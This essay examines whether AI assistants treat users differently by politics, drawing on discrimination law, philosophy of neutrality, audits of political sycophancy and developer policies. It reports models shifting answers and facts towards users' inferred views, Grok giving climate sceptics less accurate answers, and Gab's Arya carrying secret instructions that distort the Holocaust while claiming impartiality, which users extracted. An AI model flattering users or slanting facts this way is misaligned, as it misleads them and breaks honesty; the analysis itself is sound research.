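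The most disputed premise is that a user's political opinions are irrelevant to how an assistant should treat her, because opinions, unlike race, can be judged on their merits. If a user wrongly believes that a vaccine causes autism, an assistant that agrees with her to avoid giving offense serves her badly. This objection justifies disagreeing with her about vaccines, but not giving her a worse answer about mortgage rates or refusing to explain the evidence on vaccines.

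A political opinion can also be evidence that a user will use an answer to harm people. If a user says he wants to drive immigrants out of his town and then asks where they live, the assistant should refuse, as it should refuse anyone who revealed such a plan without a political motive. It can still help the same man with a tax form. Redfearn's employer faced a harder case, because Redfearn's party was hostile to his passengers but nobody had complained about his driving.

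So the analogy holds, but more narrowly than it does for race. A model should not give a user worse service because of her politics, but it does not have to agree with her.

Deborah Hellman, an American legal philosopher, argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans some of them, which means treating them as less than moral equals from a position of power. A distinction can be demeaning even if nobody has a bad motive or feels hurt. A head teacher can seat pupils on the left or right of a room by surname without demeaning anyone, but seating Black pupils on the left and white pupils on the right is demeaning, even if the seats are equally good, because of what racial separation has meant.

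On this view, most political differences in an assistant's answers are not wrongful discrimination, since being a Democrat or a Republican carries no comparable history. An assistant that gave one party's voters careful arguments and the other party's voters simplified lectures would come much closer to wrongful discrimination, because it would treat the second group as less able to think. Hellman's account gives little reason to object to flattery, because an answer that tilts towards what the user already believes does not put her down. Such flattery may be the most common way assistants treat users differently.

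### How assistants respond to a user's politics

The most detailed evidence comes from *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), an experiment with 7,500 conversations. Scripted users talked to six models about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism or, as a harmless control, pineapple on pizza. On abortion, each user had a randomly assigned identity, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and revealed it over several messages of small talk. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Other conversations opened with the question, so the model had no information about the user.

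Two AI judges decided whether each answer took a position and, if it did, scored it from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it sets out both sides without taking a position. Many people would call that a good answer to a question about abortion, so a high refusal rate here is not necessarily a fault.

| Model | Answers that took no position | Average positions, by type of user |
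|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and moved towards each user's side, but not equally far. It told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, but gave strongly conservative users a position near the middle of the scale. Grok's positions were conservative on average, and the few it gave strongly conservative users supported an almost total ban. Gemma treated everyone alike by never taking a position.

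Claude's most unusual pattern doesn't show in its average position. It took a position in 48 of 139 answers to strongly conservative users, or 35%, but in only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Under the *Ashers* test this is a difference between customers, since the question was the same each time. It is much less clear who was worse off than it was at Peter James's swimming pool. Some of the conservatives got a liberal opinion and some a conservative one, and there were too few answers to establish whether Claude tended to agree with them. A strongly conservative user might see Claude's opinion as a privilege or as an unrequested lecture, although in this experiment the user had asked for it three times.

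Refusals could also come too late to prevent different treatment. DeepSeek took no position in about three-quarters of its answers on abortion, but its replies to the user's earlier remarks had already differed with the user's politics. Its replies to the last of those remarks averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. Mistral showed a similar pattern.

Results on the other topics suggest that developers, deliberately or not, have trained their models to agree with users on some topics but not others. All six models sided with users about pineapple, and all six condemned Nazism even when the user sympathised with it. On climate change, four gave sceptics and believers nearly identical answers. Grok scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, and 6.78 with strong sceptics. About a quarter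 of its answers to sceptics sided with them outright. Gemma never rejected the consensus, but it declined to take a position in 42% to 48% of its answers to sceptics, compared with at most 4% for other users.

Timoneda tested the commercial models through developer APIs, so the consumer apps may behave differently. The results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion. By July, a later version, Grok 4.3, accommodated only conservatives, though the average score changed little, from 5.10 to 4.72, if refusals count as 5.

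A single phrase about the user's politics can change a model's answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party to six models, most of them from 2025. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the user began with "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. With "As a progressive Democrat", it rose only to between 85% and 93%.

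Törnberg and Schimmel think the models probably had little room to move further left, rather than a preference for conservatives. The models that began furthest left moved furthest right, which fits this explanation. The researchers also asked the models what the person asking wanted to hear. Without any cue about that person's politics, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. If that guess shapes their answers, a user who says nothing about politics may still get an answer tailored to a progressive.

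Users can reveal an opinion or just a political label, and the difference matters for discrimination. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately on 13 models with 450 policy dilemmas. In some prompts the user argued for one side. Others gave only a description of a political type, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", and the model had to infer what such a person would think. Both shifted answers, but a model that gave way easily to opinions did not necessarily give way to labels. A model that responds to a label is stereotyping the user, which discrimination law was designed to stop, whereas responding to an argument the user has made is ordinary conversation. Labels may also be self-fulfilling. In *Algorithmic Political Bias Can Reduce Political Polarization*, Peters (2022) responds to Ulrik Franke's concern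 that people whom software classes as liberal or conservative often come to fit the description.

Scripted users state their politics more bluntly than most people do, so tests with them probably exaggerate what happens in ordinary use. In the last four days before the November 2026 midterms, Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project tested more realistic conditions by recruiting 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked election questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, who did not know which answers had used memory, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

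Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly 0.08 points on the seven-point scale, but some answers moved much further. When a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to vote for in the Senate race, the answer went from 0 with memory off to −3 with memory on, where it recommended the Democrat. Only two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such an endorsement, both with memory on.

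The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. Tone hardly changed, and the differences in form were small. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that answers with memory on were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. These results are preliminary and may understate how much ChatGPT adapts, because even with memory off it can often access a user's name and approximate location.

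### Service or discrimination

Companies promote this kind of adaptation as a benefit. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying of ChatGPT's memory, "The more you use it, the more useful it becomes." That description is reasonable for much of what an assistant does, but whether the adaptation is fair to users with different politics depends on which part of the answer changes.

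Tone and examples can vary widely without harm. Suppose a beef farmer and a bus driver ask what a carbon tax would do. The assistant can discuss tractor fuel with the farmer and fares with the driver, and it can be brisk or gentle as each prefers. It serves both well as long as it tells them what the tax would cost and how it would affect emissions. If it leaves out emissions because it guesses that the farmer votes conservative, it gives him a worse answer, even if he likes it more.

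The facts a model gives should not depend on who is asking, and American housing law has a close precedent. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a Virginia company told Sylvia Coleman, a Black woman, that it had no flats available, but told a white man that it did. Both were testers for a fair-housing group, and Coleman had no intention of renting. The Supreme Court let her sue anyway, because the law gave her a right to truthful information about housing regardless of her race. Grok's climate answers fail a political version of this standard, because sceptics got a less accurate answer than someone Grok knew nothing about would have, even if they liked it.

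Of the ways a model can treat users differently, answering some and not others is closest to turning a customer away, which discrimination law forbids. The clearest example in Timoneda's data is Gemma's behaviour on climate change. It is also perverse, because the users least likely to know the scientific consensus were the least likely to hear it. Four models gave everyone the same answer, so equal treatment is at least possible, though a developer might object that arguing with a sceptic is unpleasant and rarely works. On abortion, Claude could treat users equally by giving its opinion to all of them or to none.

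The law is harder to apply to an assistant's own opinions, because each user can get one that she likes. GPT-5.5 turned almost nobody away. But a user who asks for an opinion usually wants to know what someone else thinks, and a model that leans towards her view falsely confirms it. If an assistant offers an opinion on a contested question, it should offer everyone the same one.

The Princeton results concern emphasis, where acceptable and unacceptable differences are hardest to tell apart. Each participant's question stayed the same, so the shift came from something in ChatGPT's memory, but that need not have been the person's party. If ChatGPT remembers that a user has diabetes, it has a good reason to say more about a candidate's plan for insulin prices, even if that may well make one candidate look better. A guess about the user's party is a bad reason, and it seems to have affected answers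 in an older experiment. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT a set of Republican or Democratic views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, then asked about other subjects. The answers for the Republican mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and those for the Democrat "democracy" and "global". The study was small and used GPT-4o, but only a guess about party connects the users' stated views to those word choices. Auditors could separate the two kinds of reason by deleting political hints from ChatGPT's memory of a user, keeping the diabetes, and asking the question again.

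Users can also request a slant. The slant is then part of the request, so the right comparator for a conservative who asks for the conservative case against a minimum wage is a liberal who asks for the same thing, and both should get an equally good essay. It is different if the assistant gives a user the conservative case because it has inferred how she votes. She may not know it has done this, and she cannot see what it would have told someone who votes differently.

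Sarah Cen, who worked on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about elections, suggested to Fortune (2025) that an assistant should begin with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the conversation shape what follows. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, even the generic answer may be written for an imagined progressive, so the developer would have to test it too. The user would also need a few more messages to get what she wanted. But if the final answer leaned her way, she would know why, because she would have asked for each change herself.

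## Neutrality of aim, of treatment and of result

An assistant can give every user the same answer to a political question and still take a side, for example by recommending the governing party to everyone. People therefore want more from a neutral assistant than consistency between users. Since the 1970s, political philosophers have debated what else neutrality requires, mostly when asking whether a government may favour one religion or way of life over another.

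Neutrality of aim means not intending to favour a side. Neutrality of treatment means applying the same rules to each side. Neutrality of result means leaving each side equally helped or hindered. Suppose an assistant will draft a speech for any party that asks. If one party employs good speechwriters and its rival can't afford any, the rival gains more from the assistant's help, even though the assistant has treated both parties alike.

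### Where the three ideas come from

In 1975 the British philosopher Alan Montefiore defined neutrality by its results, as helping or hindering each side to an equal degree. He saw that this could look unfair. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, quotes his example of two children who each ask their father for support in a quarrel. The older child is stronger and will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. By Montefiore's definition the father is neutral in both cases, but the younger child may well disagree.

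Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), took this case to show that neutrality and fairness are different. He also held that a person is neutral in the main sense of the word only if he could affect both sides' fortunes, affects them equally, and acts as he does because the effect is equal. Raz called an accidental balance "by-product neutrality". An assistant that happens to refuse requests about two parties equally often has only this kind, and could lose it in the next update.

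In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls described a state that does nothing intended to favour any "comprehensive doctrine", his term for a general view of what is right and what makes life good. He thought a state could not also be neutral in its effects, because any constitution influences which beliefs gain followers. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), borrows an example from Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989). A dull or unpopular way of life becomes harder to sustain once the law lets people leave it, but liberals do not think the state owes it compensation.

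Patten argues that neutrality of aim is too lax a standard and neutrality of result too strict. Legislators might establish the majority religion because they expect it to make the state more respected, while having no idea whether the religion is true. Their aim would be neutral between faiths, but they would plainly have favoured one. Neutrality of result would rule out that law, but also nearly every other law.

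He therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which compares what a policy gives each side instead of how each side then fares. For example, a town might open a field to any team sport. If many residents play softball but too few play cricket to hold a game, the town has still treated the two sports neutrally, because both had the same right to the field. Patten also allows comparable help in different forms, such as a skateboard park for some residents and squash courts for others.

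As in the softball field example, ChatGPT's summary of the West Virginia Senate race applied the same rule to both candidates but produced unequal results. It reported only published positions, which gave the candidates entries of different lengths.

### How far the law runs parallel

Each kind of neutrality has a rough counterpart in discrimination law. Neutrality of aim corresponds to the focus on purpose in *Feeney*, neutrality of treatment to the ban on direct discrimination, and neutrality of result to the focus on effects in *Griggs*. The encyclopedia entry *Neutrality, Political* describes the choice philosophers face in almost the same terms, as one between neutral reasons or intentions and the "more exacting" requirement of equal impact.

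The law on race and sex discrimination is stricter about motives than the philosophers' test of aim. A developer that bans jokes about the governing party purely to avoid complaints passes the philosophers' test because it isn't trying to help that party, much as the legislators with the state religion pass. It would fail if that law's standard were applied, as the council in *James* did despite its good intentions.

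The larger difference is over results. Most of these philosophers gave up on equal results, though Tahzib (2019), in an Oxford thesis, keeps consequences as one dimension of neutrality. Disparate-impact law treats unequal results as suspect. Patten argues that people are responsible for their own values, so they cannot call it unfair if an unpopular way of life does badly under equal rules. That argument does not apply to a woman who is too short for a height requirement, because she is not responsible for her height. Political parties are much more like Patten's cricketers, because they compete for support and should be able to lose it. An assistant that had to leave every party equally well off would have to help whichever one had the worst arguments.

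This difference is smaller in practice than it sounds. *Griggs* allowed unequal results if there was a good reason for them. A strong enough reason can also override Patten's duty of neutrality. He thinks the reason must be stronger when a policy concerns religion, family or conscience, so his view allows something like a proportionality test.

Which result an auditor measures also matters. Patten distinguishes how many followers a way of life has from how easily people can pursue it. For an assistant, the equivalents are whether a party gains votes and whether its supporters can get a decent speech written. A developer has no duty to equalise votes. But if the assistant writes speeches for one party's supporters and refuses another's, that is good evidence that it is not applying the same rules to both.

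### The argument that neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no AI system can fully achieve it. The argument has several independent premises, which vary in strength.

**Neutrality rests on values that are not neutral.** It affirms tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject. This is only a weak objection to neutrality because, as Patten points out, people often have partisan reasons for staying neutral. The United States might keep out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to please Sweden, and its conduct towards both countries would still be neutral.

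Moderate views are political views too, so an assistant that moves from the left to the centre has exchanged one political view for another. This is a serious problem for anyone who equates neutrality with the centre.

Doing nothing helps the stronger side. In Montefiore's example, a father who refuses to intervene in a dispute between his two children lets the stronger one win. Similarly, if an assistant declines to discuss any candidate, the one voters already know probably benefits.

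**Nobody can verify neutrality.** Consequences are uncertain, and outsiders cannot read a decision-maker's intentions.

AI models have political leanings, which they pick up from their training text and from the people who rate their answers. Even a model that is neutral on average could be slanted in a particular conversation, because its answers vary by chance.

Iwasa retells a separate argument by Raz about baselines. Uruguay had no dealings with either side when Ethiopia and Somalia went to war. Suppose it could have supplied a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. Withholding the commodity hurts the country that needs it, compared with what Uruguay could have done, but starting to supply it takes that country's side, compared with what Uruguay had been doing. Raz saw no rational way to choose between such baselines.

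The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that the right baseline is whatever help the parties could reasonably expect. Iwasa answered that reasonable expectations differ too. Sadurski's reply works better for assistants than for wars, because a developer can create the expectation by publishing what its assistant will and won't do. Users can then tell whether the assistant departs from the policy, though not whether the policy itself is fair.

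### Eight approximations and their costs

Fisher and colleagues do not conclude that developers should stop trying. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality and rate each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness to all viewpoints and the user's control over what she gets. Every technique fails at least one of these:

| Approximation | What it involves | What it fails to provide |
|---|---|---|
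| Refusal | Declining to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | Giving related information without answering | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | Setting out all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Giving all users much the same answer | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | Giving users a model that shares their politics | Safety, fairness |
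| System transparency | Disclosing a model's overall lean | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many models with different leans | Safety, clarity |

Attempts at neutrality can have drawbacks that are easy to miss. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the assistant avoids the question by replying that the current share is 30%, the user may take this as an endorsement of 30%. Setting out every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and it can produce very long answers. A refusal is fair on its own, but a system that refuses only one side's requests is biased.

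Uniform neutrality has the fewest failures in the table, but that count seems too low. The formal definition requires only that a model give roughly the same answer whatever information the system has about the user. A model that told everyone to vote for the same party would meet this definition, so uniform neutrality needs to be combined with another technique.

Neutrality through diversity depends on people consulting more than one assistant. If conservatives use a conservative model and liberals use a liberal one, hardly anyone gets a balanced answer, even though the market as a whole is balanced.

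### Whether "impossible" means "not required"

A developer has no duty to be perfectly neutral, because that is impossible. It can still have a duty to be as neutral as is practical, just as surgeons have to wash their hands even though they cannot make an operating theatre perfectly sterile.

The arguments also count against different kinds of neutrality. The arguments from inaction, baselines and uncertain consequences are good reasons not to demand equal results, which most of the philosophers had abandoned anyway. Slanted training data makes equal treatment difficult, but a developer can measure and reduce the slant, as Phan and colleagues did with consistency training. Neutrality of aim is hard to verify from outside, but a company can still decline to write an instruction that favours a party.

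Fisher and colleagues take the idea of approximation from Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". But on Iwasa's reading, Raz thought that a state could not even approximate neutrality between ideas of the good life. The two claims are compatible if degrees of neutrality make sense only after someone has chosen a baseline. An assistant can come closer to answering requests about two parties equally often, or to pleasing their supporters equally, but it cannot come closer to neutrality without a baseline. A developer that advertises a "more neutral" model should therefore say which baseline it means.

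### Neutrality as balanced approval

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) reason that neutrality is meant to keep the trust of both sides, so a neutral answer should be one that opposing sides approve of equally, and as much as possible. They can measure this standard by asking people.

For a question x and a possible answer y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' average approval. Some answers are worse than they need to be, because another answer would please one side more without pleasing the other any less. Removing these leaves a set called the Pareto frontier, P(x). The neutral answer y* is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides:

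y* = the y in P(x) that minimises |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

The study's average scores show how this works. Participants rated their agreement with "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to numbers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), so 0.75 means "agree". Six of the eight kinds of answer they tested scored as follows:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | On the frontier? |
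|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4, giving both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | No |

Grok's default answer and the two-sided answer have equally small gaps, but both sides preferred the two-sided answer, so Grok's is off the frontier. Without the frontier requirement, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral. The two-sided answer wins on these averages, but the researchers chose a winner for each issue separately, and it won on 60% of them.

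The experiment covered 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each issue, the researchers adapted ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. Five models answered all 200 questions in their default manner. GPT-5.4 also wrote a case for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph. Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues, then read one answer per issue without knowing which model had written it. They rated each answer on seven statements, for a total of 208,152 ratings.

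On average, each group's approval was only about 0.06 points, or 8%, lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued the group's own side. The drop was larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

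The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama all pleased liberals more than conservatives, with GPT showing the largest gap. Grok's answers pleased both groups almost equally overall, but only because liberals preferred its answers on abortion and affirmative action while conservatives preferred those on deportation and taxing the wealthy. The other models' leanings also varied by issue. On school vouchers and hate speech, most default answers pleased conservatives more.

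### What approval can miss

People may approve of an answer because it agrees with them. In the study, participants rated an answer arguing their own side about as fair as one that gave both views, with the balanced answer scoring at most 2% lower on average.

The formula blocks flattery of only one side, because the other side's approval falls below 0.5. It is less clear that the formula blocks answers that flatter both sides or make weak arguments that neither side notices. Stray and colleagues expect readers to mark down weak arguments for their own side and misleading arguments for the other, but they leave that for later research. Each participant also saw only one answer per issue, so they could not compare it with a better one.

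Personalisation is a bigger danger. An assistant that guessed each user's politics and argued for that user's side would score about 0.74 with conservatives and 0.75 with liberals, higher than the balanced answer scores with either group. The definition rules this out by requiring both sides to judge the same answer, but a developer that only maximised approval would not have that restriction.

Approval is also weak evidence that an answer is true. The researchers chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, over questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They suspect that pressure from both sides would make answers more accurate, but this experiment cannot show whether it does.

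A group that counts as a side has the same weight in the formula whether it makes up 10% of the population or 90%. Because the less powerful side is often the smaller one, Stray and colleagues use this to answer the objection that equal treatment preserves existing inequalities of power. Their answer would not satisfy the younger child in Montefiore's example, who wanted extra help, but they point out that opponents often disagree about which side is weaker.

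A group that isn't counted as a side gets no weight. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing the sides with a method that guarantees representation to any like-minded group of at least n/k people, where n is the population and k is the number of sides. With eight sides, a group would need at least 12.5% of the population to be guaranteed inclusion. In Sweden's 2022 election, five of the eight parties that entered parliament won a smaller share of the vote than that.

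### Whether the political centre is neutral

Iwasa uses simple arithmetic to show why an assistant's neutrality can't be defined as being in the political centre. Suppose Anna wants −4 units of some policy and Bo wants 6. The midpoint is 1, which is five units from each of them. If Carl joins them and wants 1, the midpoint favours him, and no point is equally far from all three. If the government supplied 1,000 units, the distances would be almost equal in proportion (1,004 from Anna, 994 from Bo and 999 from Carl), but the amount would be far more than any of them wants.

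*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), the Swedish study that found most models near the middle of the country's politics, shows how hard that middle is to define in practice. The study gave each model 77 writing tasks on each issue. Another model labelled every text from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against). Human coders had not yet finished checking those labels. A model's position on an issue was the average label of the texts it wrote when the prompt did not call the proposal good or bad.

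A position near 0 can mean that a model wrote balanced texts or that its one-sided texts cancelled out. Most of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 issues. The other models often supported whatever the prompt proposed. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. Repeal would take the law in the opposite direction, so such answers can average out to a position near 0 even though each is one-sided.

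The researchers stressed that Grok was the exception, and on some issues it clearly took a side. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it averaged +1.22, close to three right-wing parties, while the other models averaged about 0. But on a third legal gender it scored −0.46, close to the average of −0.38 for Sweden's eight parties, of which three were completely in favour, four completely against and one mildly against. Grok was therefore much nearer the middle of the parties than the other models were on average. Chalmers University of Technology quotes Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, as saying that Elon Musk wants Grok to be more in line with his own political views. If Grok's training follows that wish, Grok fails neutrality of aim even where its answers are near the middle.

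Measuring a model's distance from each party would also make a perfectly balanced model seem closest to whichever party gave the mildest answers, regardless of what that party believed. The parties' positions came from online voting guides, which record mild or complete agreement or disagreement but have no neutral option. A model that wrote balanced texts about everything would score 0 throughout, so it would be one point from a party that mildly agreed with a proposal and two points from a party that completely agreed. This may partly explain why all six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats. None of the differences in distance between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, so the study neither establishes nor rules out a preference for any party.

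The political centre also depends on the country. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) developed the method for American politics in *IssueBench*, and Bruinsma and colleagues report that every model in that study was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that Swedish politics is generally further left, so the same text could be centrist in Sweden and left-wing in the United States.

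Even within one country, the political centre can move quickly. Sweden's Social Democrats opposed joining NATO until spring 2022, when they reversed their position within months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. An assistant that followed the Swedish centre would have had to change what it argued about NATO at the same time, even for users who asked whether the party's reversal was right.

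## Neutrality rules written by developers and governments

Developers have mostly decided for themselves what it means for an AI assistant to be politically balanced, and they set out their definitions in documents they can revise whenever they like. Since 2025, American officials have also tried to influence these definitions through purchasing rules, consumer law and demands for internal records.

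### What the main developers require

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that sets out how its assistant, Claude, should think and behave. It compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve people of every political persuasion. By default, Claude should keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and be able to make a strong case for positions it does not hold. Claude should show this reticence where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, but should say so when the evidence is clear.

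Anthropic wrote in an earlier list of ideal behaviours that Claude should give the best case for "most viewpoints", but did not name the exceptions. The company also wanted people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. Most of these rules require neutrality of treatment, but the goal of being seen as fair concerns results and is close to balanced approval.

Anthropic has also published character traits that it has rewarded in training. One is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to avoid producing rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as propaganda. This second trait is hard to reconcile with making the best case for most viewpoints, since a campaign could print a good persuasive essay as a leaflet. A third is to respect traditional values alongside progressive ones, which looks like an attempt to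 correct a known lean.

Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*, described the political pressure around the list's publication. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. Anthropic began this training in early 2024, a year before Trump returned to office, so pressure from his administration cannot fully explain it.

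OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, puts more weight on intent. ChatGPT must not pursue its own agenda, whether by stressing some facts, omitting some viewpoints or refusing to discuss a controversial subject. It may write persuasive political texts, but not ones designed to manipulate a particular person or demographic group. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) describes objectivity as the default and promises that users who customise ChatGPT's tone will still get the same facts. It also says ChatGPT should not just echo a user's view. GPT-5.5 seems to have fallen short of this standard in Timoneda's experiment, where it moved towards each user's position on abortion.

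Under Google's guidance, the Gemini app should present several points of view on divisive topics unless the user requests a particular one. Meta set a more measurable goal when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. It said leading models had historically leaned left, and reported that Llama 4 refused unequally on less than 1% of a set of debated questions.

Elon Musk's company xAI publishes Grok's standing instructions. In mid-2025, xAI instructed Grok to look for sources representing all parties, to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. xAI deleted the last instruction after Grok praised Hitler in posts that July. The instruction about the media names no party, but it is more welcome to Republicans because they trust the American media far less than Democrats do.

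The rules also differ in what they allow an operator, meaning a business that builds its own product on a developer's model, to change:

| Developer | Kind of neutrality | Stated exceptions | What an operator may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Treatment, plus approval from all sides | Some viewpoints, unnamed; clear evidence | The political defaults, within the usage policy |
| OpenAI | Aim and treatment | Targeted manipulation | The default of objectivity, within the usage policies |
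| Google | Treatment | Requests for one particular view | The guidance covers only the Gemini app |
| Meta | Treatment, measured by refusals | None | Almost anything, because operators can download and retrain Llama |
| xAI | Aim (seeking the truth) | None | The standing instructions |

None of the five promises to leave political parties equally well off.

Anthropic states in a footnote that operators can configure Claude to reflect their own values. This is reasonable, since a church or a trade union may well want an assistant that shares its outlook. But a visitor to a news website may then be talking to Claude or GPT with a slant that the developer would not allow in its own app, so she cannot rely on the developer's pledge of neutrality there.

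### Whether general assistants owe more than partisan ones

There are reasons to expect neutrality from an assistant even though few people object to a magazine that supports one party. One company's instructions shape millions of conversations. Because those conversations are private, rivals can't quote a slant as they could if a newspaper printed it, and it can last for months before an auditor finds it. Only a few companies make the models on which most assistants run, so a user who wants a different outlook has limited choice.

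Users' trust in AI is a weaker argument for neutrality rules than it looks. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer issue because Americans increasingly get information through them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further and argued that users accept more than 90% of answers without checking them. It relied on research by Anthropic in which 8.7% of users checked important facts in their conversations with Claude. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), writing for a technology policy think tank, reply that the other users may have been busy or lazy. Those users may also have checked somewhere else, which Anthropic would not have seen. Few Americans told AP-NORC pollsters that they trusted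 chatbots much for information about the government.

Developers can respond that an assistant's answers are the developers' own speech, because turning a base model into an assistant involves decisions about values. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by those two groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which all campaign for digital rights, argues that there is no "unaltered" version of an assistant for a developer to return to. Even so, a developer that advertises neutrality should seriously try to approach it.

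The other argument against a special duty is that users can choose among assistants and, as Szóka and colleagues point out, ask several the same question and compare the answers. That works only if the user already suspects a slant and the other assistants do not share it. Four of the five models that Stray and colleagues tested pleased liberals more than conservatives by default, so a user who compared one of them with the other three might have found nothing wrong.

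User choice is a better defence of political slant when a product is openly partisan. A company that offers its assistant to everyone as impartial invites people to rely on it in a way that the maker of a conservative or socialist assistant does not. The duty of neutrality should therefore be stronger for the general product, even if both products use equally capable models.

### Gab's Arya and the limits of disclosure

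Gab, an American social network popular with the far right, launched an AI assistant called Arya in 2024. Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, promotes the company's AI as a Christian, right-wing alternative to Silicon Valley's, so anyone who opens Arya on Gab can expect conservative answers.

In 2024, users got Arya to print its undisclosed instructions, which told it to believe that climate change was a scam, that the 2020 election was rigged and that the Holocaust narrative was exaggerated. The same instructions described Arya as unbiased and impartial, and told it to keep the instructions secret.

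A label such as "conservative" is enough to warn users about an assistant's values and which arguments it will stress. If Arya makes a strong case for lower immigration and a weak one for higher immigration, its users are getting roughly what they chose. But the label does not warn them that Arya will misstate what happened at Auschwitz, and most conservatives would be insulted by the idea that it should. The label is also lost when a user pastes Arya's answer into a school essay or a local Facebook group, where nobody knows its source.

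Users would learn more if developers published their models' instructions. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation suggest that a law might require this for commercial models, and cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported at least some disclosure of instructions. Such a law would have made Arya's instructions public, but it would not reveal a slant that comes from training. Rozado's Rightwing GPT, for example, got its slant from skewed training texts, so its instructions could have been neutral.

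### Rules for what the government buys

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and they must be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

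The rule mainly covers what a developer does intentionally. A model that leans left because of its training text could therefore comply, while one instructed to promote diversity could not. The rule also exempts visible judgements, so a developer could in principle sell the government a slanted model if it disclosed the slant.

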